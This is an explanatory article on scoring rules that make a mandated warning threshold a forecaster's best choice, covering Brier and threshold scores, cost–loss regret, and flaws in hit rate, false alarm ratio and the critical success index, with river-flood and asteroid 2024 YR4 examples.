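# Scoring rules for forecasters who must warn at a set probability

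## What is a warning directive, and how could a forecaster gain by departing from it?

A warning directive is a rule that tells a forecaster how to turn a probability into a warning. The simplest kind sets a single number, the mandated threshold, and requires a warning whenever the probability of some harmful event is above it. Weather services and astronomers who track asteroids work under such rules. With a clear rule, two forecasters who assess a hazard the same way will issue the same warning. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, advise weather services to settle the criteria with their main stakeholders. That seems right, because a threshold is a judgement about how many unneeded warnings people will accept to have fewer unannounced disasters.

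Suppose an agency tells a river forecaster to warn a town whenever the chance of flooding the next day exceeds a threshold t of 20%. Her belief p about that chance is 15% on Monday and 22% on Thursday, so the directive requires her to stay silent on Monday and issue a warning on Thursday.

Only the forecaster can see p. If the river floods after her silence on Monday, that doesn't prove she disobeyed the directive, since floods should follow about 15 in every 100 such days. The agency therefore cannot check her obedience one decision at a time. It can instead judge her record by a method that makes obeying the directive her best choice, if such a method exists.

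### The published probability and the warning

Each day the forecaster makes two reports, a probability in the bulletin and a decision to warn or stay silent. If she prints her true estimate of 15% and warns anyway, she openly breaches the directive. She might instead print 19% and stay silent when she believes the probability is high enough to require a warning. An auditor who compares the bulletin with her silence will then find no breach of the directive.

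A published probability can differ from the forecaster's belief without any bad faith, as Australian thunderstorm forecasts show. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes the practice of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology in the summer of 2022–23. Its outlooks for emergency services classed thunderstorms as "possible" from a 10% chance and "likely" from 30%. In the public forecasts for most of the tropics, meteorologists raised the thunderstorm probability to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, and the raised figure put a thunderstorm icon on the forecast. They were following a house rule, and there is no sign that anyone gained from it, but a reader who took the 30% for the meteorologist's own estimate would sometimes have been wrong.

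### Scores and what they reward

A scoring rule assigns a number to a published probability once the outcome is known, and here a lower number is better. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, where a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0. If the forecaster publishes 15% on Monday, she scores 0.85² = 0.7225 if the river floods and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it does not.

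Her expected score is the average of those two numbers, weighted by her own belief: 0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 = 0.1275. More generally, if she believes p and prints x, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

She cannot change the first term. The second is zero when she publishes the probability she believes and positive otherwise, so if she publishes 21% on Monday to justify a warning, her expected score rises to 0.1311.

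A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. A score that gives one penalty point whenever the published probability falls on the wrong side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. On Monday every figure below 50% has the same expected penalty of 0.15, so the forecaster could print 45% without doing worse. An improper score can reward a false report. If the agency penalizes her by the absolute difference between probability and outcome, not its square, an honest 15% has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. Printing 0% lowers that to 0.15, so she does best by declaring the flood impossible. On Thursday the same reasoning leads her to print 0% again.

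Warnings need a different standard from probabilities. A forecaster who warns at 22% does not believe that a flood will come; she thinks it unlikely. Wilson and Ebert, two researchers on forecast verification, point out that a yes-or-no forecast almost never matches what the forecaster thinks, because she is rarely certain either way. Sincerity therefore cannot settle whether she should have warned, and the directive has to. A score for warnings is *consistent* with a directive if following the directive gives the forecaster the best expected score, whatever her belief happens to be. For a threshold directive this means that

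p · S(warn, flood) + (1 − p) · S(warn, no flood)

must be no larger than the same sum for silence whenever p is above t, and no smaller whenever p is below t. S stands for the penalty in each case.

Many natural ways of judging warnings fail this test. Suppose the agency counts mistakes, giving one penalty point for a false alarm (a warning without a flood) and one for a miss (a flood without a warning). On Thursday the forecaster expects 0.78 points if she warns and 0.22 if she doesn't, so she does better by disobeying the directive. With the penalties derived in the next section, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss, she expects 0.156 points if she warns and 0.176 if she doesn't, so she does better by obeying.

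The behaviour that all of this is meant to prevent is called *hedging*. The meteorologist Allan Murphy defined it in 1978 as any difference between a forecaster's judgement and forecast. Wilson and Ebert give the example of someone who believes 50% but issues 20% to improve a verification score. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) distinguish this difference from the question of whether it helps, and call hedging beneficial when it improves the expected score. For warnings, it is more useful to say that a forecaster hedges only when she departs from her belief or from the directive in order to gain by it. Printing 0% on Monday under the unsquared score is hedging, and the gain is 0.255 − 0.15 = 0.105.

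### Where the idea of a directive came from

In 1967 Murphy and Edward Epstein published a short note containing two maxims about hedging, which Jolliffe compares in *Playing the score*. The first is that meteorologists should not hedge, because the probabilities they publish should express their true beliefs. The second, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that a meteorologist whose forecasts are evaluated by a particular scoring system can and should be expected to hedge for the best possible score. Both are plausible, but a forecaster can't follow both under a score that rewards hedging. Jolliffe recommends using only scores that hedging cannot improve, so that the two maxims lead to the same forecast.

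That works for probabilities but leaves open what to do when the forecaster has to issue a single number or a yes or no. Murphy and Harald Daan addressed this in 1985. They assumed that forecasters receive a "directive" on how to arrive at the forecast, and asked for an evaluation measure to match it. Their example was a forecaster instructed to give the expected value of some quantity. Squared error suits that instruction because the mean of the forecaster's probability distribution minimises expected squared error. A directive to forecast an event when its probability exceeds a set level applies the same idea to a yes-or-no forecast. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) uses this directive as one of its two standard examples.

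*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much can go wrong without a directive by simulating three forecasters of a volatile asset price. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean. The optimist forecast 5 every day, and the pessimist 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had clearly the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which is the miss as a fraction of the forecast, at 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97.

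Neither winner knew anything about the prices. The statistician lost because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median. Nobody had told her this, so she forecast a different quantity. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster who had the same knowledge as the statistician but also knew each score in advance and tailored his forecasts to it. He did at least as well as the other three on every measure, and cut the absolute error to 0.86.

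Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either disclose the score beforehand or name the feature of the probability distribution that the forecaster is to report, and then use a score consistent with it. For the river forecaster, these two options are nearly the same. If the agency tells her only that it will count her mistakes, she can work out that she should warn above 50%, so the score implies a directive. If the agency gives her the 20% rule and then counts mistakes, the rule and the score conflict whenever her probability is between 20% and 50%. Jolliffe wondered whether it might be better to reverse the definition of consistency and ask whether a directive is consistent with a score. That is probably more realistic for a forecaster whose pay depends on the score.

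### Three ways to gain

A badly chosen score is the first source of gain, and the easiest to remove, since the agency controls it.

The forecaster may also have a stake in the consequences of a warning. For example, the town may have to pay for an evacuation each time, and the mayor who resents the bill may also decide whether to renew her contract. A proper or consistent score does not remove this pressure, because it guarantees only that she cannot improve her expected score by departing from her belief or the directive. Under a strictly proper score, any departure from her belief worsens her expected score, but perhaps only slightly. If she publishes 19% on Thursday instead of the 22% she believes, her expected Brier score worsens by 0.03², or 0.0009, which a fairly mild dislike of evacuations could outweigh.

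The third possible gain is in reputation or rank. If the townspeople remember only the floods that nobody announced, warning every day protects the forecaster's reputation, and on Monday it spares her a 15% chance of disgrace. Competing for rank can reward misreporting even under a strictly proper score. Suppose a rival also believes 15% on Monday and reports it, and the agency gives a prize to whichever of them has the lower Brier score, tossing a coin if they tie. If our forecaster reports 15%, they tie and she has a 50% chance of the prize. If she reports 10%, she wins if there is no flood, which she thinks is 85% likely. Her expected score worsens from 0.1275 to 0.13, but her chance of the prize rises to 85%, because the prize goes to the lower score however small the difference.

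### Directives in use

Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, issues yellow, amber and red warnings. The Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised* explains that forecasters choose the colour using an impact–likelihood matrix, which combines how severe the effects could be with how likely they are. Every warning includes its matrix under "Further Details", so the public can see a rough likelihood as well as the colour. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* notes that yellow and amber each cover a range of impacts and likelihoods, so readers can't work out the likelihood from the colour alone. Taggart and Wilke credit the Met Office with pioneering such matrices for weather warnings more than a decade ago. The World Meteorological Organization has since endorsed the approach, and the services of Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados are among those that have adopted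 it. A matrix is a directive only to the extent that its categories are well defined, which is one of several difficulties with having more than one warning level.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-recommended collaboration of observatories and orbit specialists, has a directive much closer to the river forecaster's. It issues a notification when an object larger than roughly 10 metres has more than a 1% probability of hitting the Earth. IAWN first had to apply this rule in early 2025.

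A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres, at NASA, at the European Space Agency and in Italy, initially put the probability of an impact in December 2032 at about 0.05%. In the second half of January, their estimates were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). All three were below the threshold, one only just, and a little more data could have put the centres on opposite sides of it. When there are several forecasters, a threshold directive has to specify whose probability counts.

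According to the minutes of IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), the probability crossed 1% on 27 January. The formal notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), followed two days later. It gave the probability as 1.3% and the likely size as 40 to 90 metres, and warned that the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%. On 4 February the committee agreed to issue its next formal notification if the probability rose above 10%, dropped below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

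The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004%, or one chance in 26,000.

As far as the record goes, the network did what its directive required. It had little room to do otherwise, because three centres were checking one another's calculations and posting the results on their websites. The river forecaster, by contrast, may be the only person who knows that her probability is 22%. The case also shows why a plain count of mistakes would be a poor way to score forecasters when the threshold is low. On 29 January a notification had a 98.7% chance of being a false alarm and silence had a 1.3% chance of being a miss, so an official judged by that count would have kept quiet.

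## Which score makes the mandated threshold the forecaster's best choice?

Suppose the agency charges the forecaster f points for a false alarm, m points for a miss, and nothing when her warning or her silence turns out to be right. If she believes that the chance of a flood is p, she expects to pay f(1 − p) for a warning, which costs her something only when no flood follows. For silence she expects to pay mp. Warning is the cheaper choice when f(1 − p) < mp, which is the same as

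p > f / (f + m).

The agency wants her to switch from silence to warning at t, and the simplest penalties that achieve this are f = t and m = 1 − t. Together they make up the threshold score:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0 | t |
| Silence | 1 − t | 0 |

Under the 20% rule, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. On Monday the forecaster puts the probability at 15%, so her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 if she warns and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 if she stays silent. She does better by staying silent, as the directive requires.

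The gap between the two expected penalties is

t(1 − p) − (1 − t)p = t − p,

because the two terms in tp cancel. Warning is therefore better exactly when p exceeds t, and the wrong choice costs her |p − t|, the distance between her belief and the threshold. That is 0.05 on Monday and 0.02 on Thursday, when she believes 22%. The agency never has to learn what p was. It needs only a record of the warnings and the floods.

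The score also works at very low thresholds, where a simple count of mistakes fails. For the asteroid network's 1% rule, the penalty is 0.01 for a false alarm and 0.99 for a missed impact. When the probability of an impact was 1.3%, the expected penalty was 0.01 × 0.987, or about 0.0099, for notifying and 0.99 × 0.013, or about 0.0129, for staying silent, so notifying was the better choice.

### How much freedom the agency has

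The agency can multiply both penalties by the same positive number, which only changes the unit. It can also add an amount that depends only on the outcome, for example by deducting half a point after any flood, whether or not the forecaster warned. She cannot influence that deduction, so it does not affect her choice. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, proves that both changes keep any consistent score consistent.

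Nothing else can change. To see why, let all four results carry a penalty: h for a hit (a warning followed by a flood), f for a false alarm, m for a miss and c for a correct silence. Warning is better when

p(m − h) > (1 − p)(f − c).

The forecaster's best choice depends only on how much worse a miss scores than a hit and how much worse a false alarm scores than a correct silence. Both differences must be positive, and their ratio must be (1 − t) to t for the best choice to switch from silence to warning at t. Every score that favours warning above t and silence below it is therefore the threshold score times a positive number, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, reaches the same conclusion for programs that sort cases into two classes, where a table of four costs has essentially one degree of freedom as far as decisions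 go.

An agency could easily change the ratio of the penalties by accident. Suppose it wants to emphasize floods, so it doubles all penalties on days when the river floods. The penalty for a miss is now 1.6 and the penalty for a false alarm is still 0.2, so the forecaster should warn whenever her probability is above 0.2/1.8, or about 11%. If the agency instead doubled both penalties for the whole wet season and announced this beforehand, the threshold would stay at 20%. If it removed the penalty for false alarms, no strategy would score better than warning every day.

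Adding a term that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the forecaster's best choice, but it does change the totals. Elkan gives the example of a data set on German loan applicants, which came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan calls this table contradictory, since a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant is. The objection is sound as bookkeeping, but the table still leads to the right decisions. If the bank gains 1 on a good loan and loses 5 on a bad one, it should lend when the chance of repayment is above 5/6, and the disputed table gives the same cut-off. Its total costs can mislead, however, when someone compares two groups with different numbers of defaulters.

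When a warning score includes a term that depends only on the outcome, that term adds the same amount to the scores of two forecasters who covered the same days on the same river, so it cannot affect their ranking. It can reverse the ranking if they covered different rivers.

### A user who pays to avoid a loss

The two penalties also correspond to costs for the people who receive the warnings. In meteorologists' cost–loss model, a user can pay an amount C for protection that prevents a larger loss L. Protection costs C whatever happens, and going without it costs pL on average, so the user should act when the probability p exceeds C/L. A shopkeeper by the river who can move his stock upstairs for $200, and would otherwise lose $1,000 of it in a flood, should move it when the chance of a flood is above 20%.

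Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts based on fixed risk measures*, convert these expenses into a score by subtracting what someone with perfect foresight would have spent. If the shopkeeper moves his stock and no flood comes, he has wasted $200. If he leaves it and the river floods, he loses $1,000, but with perfect foresight he would still have spent $200, so the mistake cost him $800. Economists call this difference *regret*. In general, the regret is C after a false alarm and L − C after a miss. Both equal L times the threshold score with t = C/L.

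Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that converting money spent to regret subtracts an amount that depends only on the outcome, so it cannot change the best decision. They use a bet as their illustration. If losing would cost 20, say, and winning would bring a net gain of 80, the bet is worth taking when the chance of winning is above 20%.

If the shopkeeper acts on every warning and only on warnings, his average regret is $1,000 times the forecaster's average threshold score. A warning on Monday would make him spend $200 to avoid an expected loss of $150, leaving him $50 worse off on average. This is $1,000 times the 0.05 that the forecaster would lose by disobeying. The threshold score therefore penalizes a forecaster's bad decisions in proportion to the harm they do to such a user, which is a good reason to prefer it even apart from incentives.

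The model is crude, though. Moving the stock may save only half of it, in which case L should be the $500 he avoids losing, and his threshold rises to 40%. The score also measures regret only for users whose C/L is close to t. A neighbour who can protect $1,000 of goods with $50 of sandbags should act when the probability is above 5%, so she is left unprotected on Monday because the forecaster doesn't issue a warning.

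### From a ratio of harms to a threshold

Few people could put a figure on C and L for a whole town. It is easier to ask them how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. If the answer is r times as bad, then

t = 1 / (1 + r).

Taggart and Wilke illustrate the calculation with an invented river town. At three metres the river covers a low causeway and causes long detours. The townspeople think a miss and a false alarm about equally troublesome, which gives a threshold of 50%. At four metres the water closes the primary school, a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 25%. At six metres the flood cuts off a third of the town. A miss is then four times as bad, and the threshold is 20%. (Scoring several such levels together is a separate problem.)

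The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad an existing directive implies a miss is relative to a false alarm. The asteroid network's 1% rule makes sense if failing to notify is 99 times as bad as notifying unnecessarily. A 90% rule would mean that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. A committee that picked its threshold because it was a round number may find that it didn't intend the ratio the threshold implies.

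The wording of the question can mislead. A flood costs the shopkeeper five times as much as moving the stock, but a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, because he would have paid the $200 to move the stock even with a correct warning. If the agency puts 5 into the formula instead of 4, it gets a threshold of about 17%, which is too low for him.

Taggart and colleagues say the ratio for a service commissioned by a business should be based on that business's costs and losses. For public warnings, they call for engaging with the community about how much risk it will tolerate. They observe that weather agencies have long experience deciding how much rain or wind counts as severe, but less often explicitly choose the probability at which to warn. They also expect that an early warning should often require a higher probability than one issued at the usual time, so that the agency has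 fewer warnings to retract.

False alarms weaken trust and make people less willing to respond. But Taggart and colleagues cite a study by LeClerc and Joslyn which suggests that this effect is moderate, and that stating the probability clearly builds trust more than false alarms weaken it. Taggart and colleagues infer that a range of thresholds could suit a public service. This is reassuring for scoring, because the threshold score requires that everyone know t in advance, but not that t be the one correct threshold, if one exists.

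The forecaster is probably the wrong person to choose the threshold t. She is an expert on rivers, but setting the ratio means weighing a wasted evacuation against an unannounced flood. The people who would bear those harms, or officials who answer to them, are better placed to judge that. If she could choose t after forming her own estimate, she could justify either warning or staying silent. Before t is chosen, however, she can tell the town roughly how many false alarms a 20% rule would bring in a typical year.

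Even a well-chosen threshold will not suit everybody. Taggart and colleagues accept that no warning service can maximise the benefit to every user when users differ. The neighbour with the sandbags needs the forecaster to report the probability honestly as well as issue the warning.

### What the threshold score leaves open

When p is exactly t, warning and staying silent have the same expected penalty, t(1 − t), or 0.16 under the 20% rule, so the directive must specify which to choose. Ehm and colleagues count a forecast of exactly the threshold as silence, while Taggart and Wilke count it as a warning. Both conventions give a consistent score.

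The incentive is weak when the forecaster's probability is just above or below t. A forecaster who believes 21% loses only 0.01 by staying silent. This is proportionate to the shopkeeper's loss, which is also small, but a forecaster with a small stake in the consequences could let that stake outweigh the score.

The threshold score does even less to encourage the forecaster to publish her true probability. The agency can apply it to the figure in the bulletin by treating any figure above t as a warning. On Thursday, 22%, 45% and 100% then all have the same expected penalty of 0.156, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. If this were her only score, the forecaster would have no reason to distinguish a 22% day from a 90% day.

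The Australian thunderstorm forecasts suggest what happens when forecasters concentrate on particular thresholds. Besides raising some probabilities to 30%, the meteorologists regularly held others just below 30% to match an outlook that called storms "possible". Loveday and colleagues compared these official forecasts with the automated ones the meteorologists had started from. The official forecasts were significantly better for users who act at a threshold between 30% and 53%, but worse for those with thresholds between 22% and 29%. Errors spiked at 28%, which Loveday and colleagues attribute to the held-down probabilities. House practice produced this pattern, but a score with a single threshold would give forecasters no reason to avoid it.

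### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

One way to reward the whole probability is to score it at every threshold. For example, a large group of users might have thresholds θ spread evenly from 0 to 1. The forecaster publishes a probability x, each user acts if x is above their θ, and each incurs the threshold score for that θ.

If no flood comes, the users with θ below x have acted needlessly, and each pays θ. If the river floods, the users with θ at or above x have failed to act, and each pays 1 − θ. The averages over the whole group are

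no flood: ∫₀ˣ θ dθ = x²/2

flood: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)²/2.

Doubling the average penalties gives x² and (1 − x)², which is the Brier score. For Monday's 15% forecast, the average penalty if the river floods is 0.85²/2 = 0.36125, and doubling it gives the Brier score of 0.7225.

This also explains why the Brier penalty for a small distortion is so small. If the forecaster publishes 19% on Thursday instead of 22%, she misleads only the few users with thresholds between those two numbers. Each of them loses the difference between 22% and their own threshold, which is at most 0.03. The average loss over the whole group is 0.03²/2, and doubling it gives the Brier penalty of 0.0009.

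Apart from technical conditions and conventions such as the choice of unit, every proper score for a yes-or-no event, including the Brier score, is a weighted sum of threshold scores with no negative weights. Ehm and colleagues credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Schervish's method compares forecasters on a finite record and includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases.

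Proper scores thus differ only in how they weight the thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, uses weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The threshold score for a directive puts all its weight on t.

For this reason, two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 22%, and one forecaster publishes 19% and another 40%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.1725 against 0.2040. But under the 20% rule only the second warns, and so has the better expected threshold score, 0.156 against 0.176. The second forecaster is therefore more useful to the shopkeeper, despite having the worse estimate.

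Ehm and colleagues propose plotting each forecaster's average threshold score against θ, and call the plot a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every θ, that forecaster has the better record under every proper score. If the curves cross, there are two proper scores that rank the forecasters in opposite orders, as Loveday and colleagues explain. An agency that has issued a directive has already specified the θ that matters most to it, so it should not rank forecasters by the Brier score alone.

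### Scoring the warning and the probability together

The agency can get both an honest probability and a warning decision that follows the mandated threshold t by adding the two scores. The forecaster's combined score for the day is the Brier score of the probability she publishes plus the threshold score of her decision to warn or stay silent. The published probability affects only the Brier score, and the decision affects only the threshold score. She therefore does best by publishing the probability p that she believes, warning if p is above t and staying silent if it is below. If she publishes x instead, she loses (x − p)² on average, and if she also makes the wrong decision about the warning, she loses a further |p − t| on average.

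If she prints 19% on Thursday to excuse not issuing a warning, her penalty under the combined score is 0.0209, about 23 times her penalty under the Brier score alone. She could reduce it to 0.0009 by printing 19% and issuing the warning anyway, but then anyone reading the bulletin could see that she had breached the directive.

Alternatively, the agency can take the second decision away from her and issue a warning automatically whenever her published figure is above t. That figure then determines both parts of the score. The sum is still strictly proper, because the honest figure is the only best one for the Brier part and no figure beats it on the threshold part. Brehmer proves more generally that adding a consistent score to a strictly consistent one gives a strictly consistent score. The automatic rule also removes the indifference at p = t, because the Brier part makes t the only best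 figure to publish, and publishing t does not trigger a warning.

The agency decides how much the warning should count relative to the probability. It can multiply the threshold part by any positive number k without changing the best report. With k = 10, the forecaster would lose 0.2 for wrongly staying silent on Thursday, on top of anything she loses on the probability. A large k seems right where most residents wait for the official warning and few read the bulletin. The Brier part deserves more weight where farmers, shops and hospitals all act on the published probability at thresholds of their own.

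The combined score still does little to stop a forecaster from exaggerating on days when she would warn anyway. If she publishes 30% on Thursday instead of 22%, she loses only 0.08², or 0.0064. If many of an agency's users have thresholds between 20% and 30%, the agency can put extra weight on that range. As long as no weight is negative and the Brier part remains, the honest figure is still her single best report.

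## Which common warning statistics reward warning too often or too rarely?

Weather agencies commonly judge warnings by statistics built from four counts: hits (h), misses (m), false alarms (f) and correct silences (c). Each statistic creates an effective threshold, the probability above which a forecaster improves her score by warning. This threshold usually differs from the one in her directive.

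Suppose the river forecaster has covered 1,000 days. She put the chance of a flood at 1% on 800 of them, 10% on 100, 25% on 60 and 80% on 40. The river flooded exactly as often as she expected, on 8, 10, 15 and 32 days in the four groups, or 65 in all. Under the 20% rule, she should have warned on the 100 days when the chance was 25% or 80%. The last column below shows her total threshold score for t = 20%, where a lower score is better.

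| Warns on | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index | Peirce score | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 65 | 0 | 935 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 187 |
| Days at 10% or more | 57 | 8 | 143 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 35 |
| Days at 25% or more (the directive) | 47 | 18 | 53 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 25 |
| Days at 80% | 32 | 33 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 28 |
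| No day | 0 | 65 | 0 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 52 |

Only the threshold score is best when she follows the directive.

### Hit rate and false alarm ratio

The hit rate, or probability of detection, is the share of floods that she warned about:

hit rate = h / (h + m).

The hit rate does not include false alarms, so an extra warning can raise it but never lower it. The effective probability threshold for warning is therefore zero. Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson (2010) point out in *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* that a one-line program that always predicted the event would have a perfect hit rate.

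The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed:

false alarm ratio = f / (h + f).

This ratio rewards warning too rarely. Another warning improves it, on average, only if the chance of a flood is higher than the share of the forecaster's past warnings that were right. After 47 hits and 53 false alarms, that share is 47%. If she had warned only on the days with an 80% chance of a flood, the share would be 80%, and a new warning would improve the ratio only if the chance were above 80%. The effective threshold therefore rises towards 100% as her ratio improves. A forecaster who never warns has no false alarms, but her ratio is undefined (0/0).

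Many agencies publish both the hit rate and the false alarm ratio. Taggart and colleagues object that the two together do not give forecasters a clear directive and in general cannot be used to rank two warning systems. If the river forecaster warns only on the 80% days, her false alarm ratio improves from 0.53 to 0.20, but her hit rate worsens from 0.72 to 0.49. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which neither figure includes.

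The ratio of false alarms to misses is a poor guide to whether a forecaster is warning at the set probability. Under the 20% rule a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so an agency might expect an obedient forecaster to have four false alarms for every miss. The river forecaster followed the rule and had 53 false alarms and 18 misses, or about three to one. To reach four to one, she would have to break the rule by warning on about 15 of the days when she put the chance at 10%. Taggart and colleagues found in simulations that the ratio was a badly biased guide to the threshold a forecaster was using, even when her probabilities were perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happened as often as she forecast.

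A less familiar statistic, the extreme dependency score, has the same defect as the hit rate. If s is the share of days with a flood and q is the share of days with a hit, the score is

2 ln(s) / ln(q) − 1.

Unlike many other scores, this score does not shrink towards zero as the event becomes rarer, so Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004), in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, recommended it for rare events. But its formula also leaves out false alarms. The river forecaster scores 0.79 under the directive, but she would score a perfect 1 if she warned every day, because q would then equal s. Taggart and colleagues report that the German weather service's short-range warnings were nevertheless assessed with it in 2018. Two of the score's developers, Ferro and Stephenson, had advised analysts in 2011 to first adjust the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events. This removes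 the reward for constant warning, but the number of events, rather than the directive, then determines the number of warnings.

### A target for both figures

A target that sets a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm ratio at least rules out both warning every day and never warning. In 2022, Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology described such a target for the Bureau's fire weather warnings. Each year, the Bureau aimed for a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4 in every reporting region.

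To find out what this target encourages, they simulated forecasters with perfectly calibrated probabilities. They varied how precise the forecasts were and how often the event occurred, from 1% to 25% of cases, and estimated the chance of meeting the target at each possible warning threshold. Warning when the probability exceeds roughly 30% was a workable way to start the year. But the best threshold changed with the precision of the forecasts and the frequency of the event, so the target does not imply a single warning threshold.

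The probability at which a forecaster does best to warn also changes during the year. Suppose that by late in the year a fire forecaster has 30 hits, 8 misses and 21 false alarms. Her hit rate is 0.79, above the minimum, but her false alarm ratio is 0.41. Two more hits and no more false alarms would bring the ratio down to 21/53, just under the 0.40 limit. With 32 hits, she could have five more misses and still meet the minimum hit rate. If she expects at least two days when dangerous fire weather is almost certain, she does best to warn only on those and ignore a day when the chance is 50%. Taggart and colleagues call this sort of outcome highly undesirable.

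These statistics can also encourage a forecaster to warn too often. A forecaster with 20 hits, 9 misses and 4 false alarms has a hit rate of 0.69, and one more hit would raise it to 0.70. She could then have as many as 14 false alarms without exceeding the maximum false alarm ratio, so she has an incentive to warn on up to ten doubtful days in the hope of catching one event. In both cases, the town receives different warnings in December than it would have received in January for the same danger.

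Even without such manoeuvres, a target like this gives the best forecasters little incentive to improve. Taggart and colleagues found that accurate systems would almost certainly meet it under a wide range of warning rules. When the event is rarer, forecasters need more skill to meet the same target. The river forecaster could not have met it with any threshold, because to reach a hit rate of 0.7 she would have had to warn on most of the 25% days, and more than half of all her warnings would then have been false alarms.

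### The critical success index

The critical success index combines hits, misses and false alarms in a single figure:

CSI = h / (h + m + f).

The threat score leaves out correct silences, and it is popular for rare events mainly because hundreds of easy quiet days would otherwise dominate the result. Gilbert devised it in 1884, and Stephenson and colleagues trace its later names, "threat score" and "critical success index", to papers of 1949 and 1975. It is still in use. *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025) used it to compare rain forecasts from AI models with those of a conventional weather model.

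To find the effective threshold, let N = h + m + f be the total so far and suppose the forecaster has one more decision to make. If she warns, the index becomes (h + 1)/(N + 1) after a flood and h/(N + 1) otherwise. If she stays silent, it becomes h/(N + 1) after a flood and remains h/N otherwise. Weighting these results by p and 1 − p and comparing them shows that warning is better when

p > h / (2h + m + f).

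Taggart and colleagues credit this rule to a 1989 paper by Mason. The right-hand side is the same as CSI/(1 + CSI), so the threshold depends on how well the forecaster has done up to now:

| Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilful | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| More skilful | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

If both forecasters believe that the chance of a flood is 30%, the index rewards the less skilful one for warning and the more skilful one for staying silent. A false alarm lowers the index in proportion to its present value, so it lowers a good forecaster's index more. A forecaster with no hits has an index of zero, which a false alarm cannot lower, so she should warn however small the chance of a flood. Since the index cannot exceed 1, the threshold for warning is never above 50%.

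The index therefore rewards forecasters for warning at different probabilities, even when a directive sets the same one for all of them. It rewards warning at a mandated threshold t only when the forecaster's index is t/(1 − t), which is 0.25 for the 20% rule. The river forecaster's index under the directive is 0.40. She could raise it to 0.44 by not warning on the 60 days when she put the chance of a flood at 25%, but the river would flood on 15 of those days.

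Taggart and colleagues also point out that the index gives early warnings a lower effective threshold, because forecasts made further ahead are usually less accurate. But they would often want a higher threshold for early warnings.

### The case for equitable scores

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley published the results of a set of tornado forecasts. According to Stephenson and colleagues, he had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so he was right 96.6% of the time. Gilbert replied that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

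Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his positive forecasts, although tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all cases. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed a score in the same year that gives him credit for this:

Peirce score = h / (h + m) − f / (f + c).

The second term is the share of quiet days on which the forecaster raised a false alarm. It is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were false. Finley scores 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52. Never warning scores 0 − 0 = 0, always warning scores 1 − 1 = 0, and warning at random scores zero on average.

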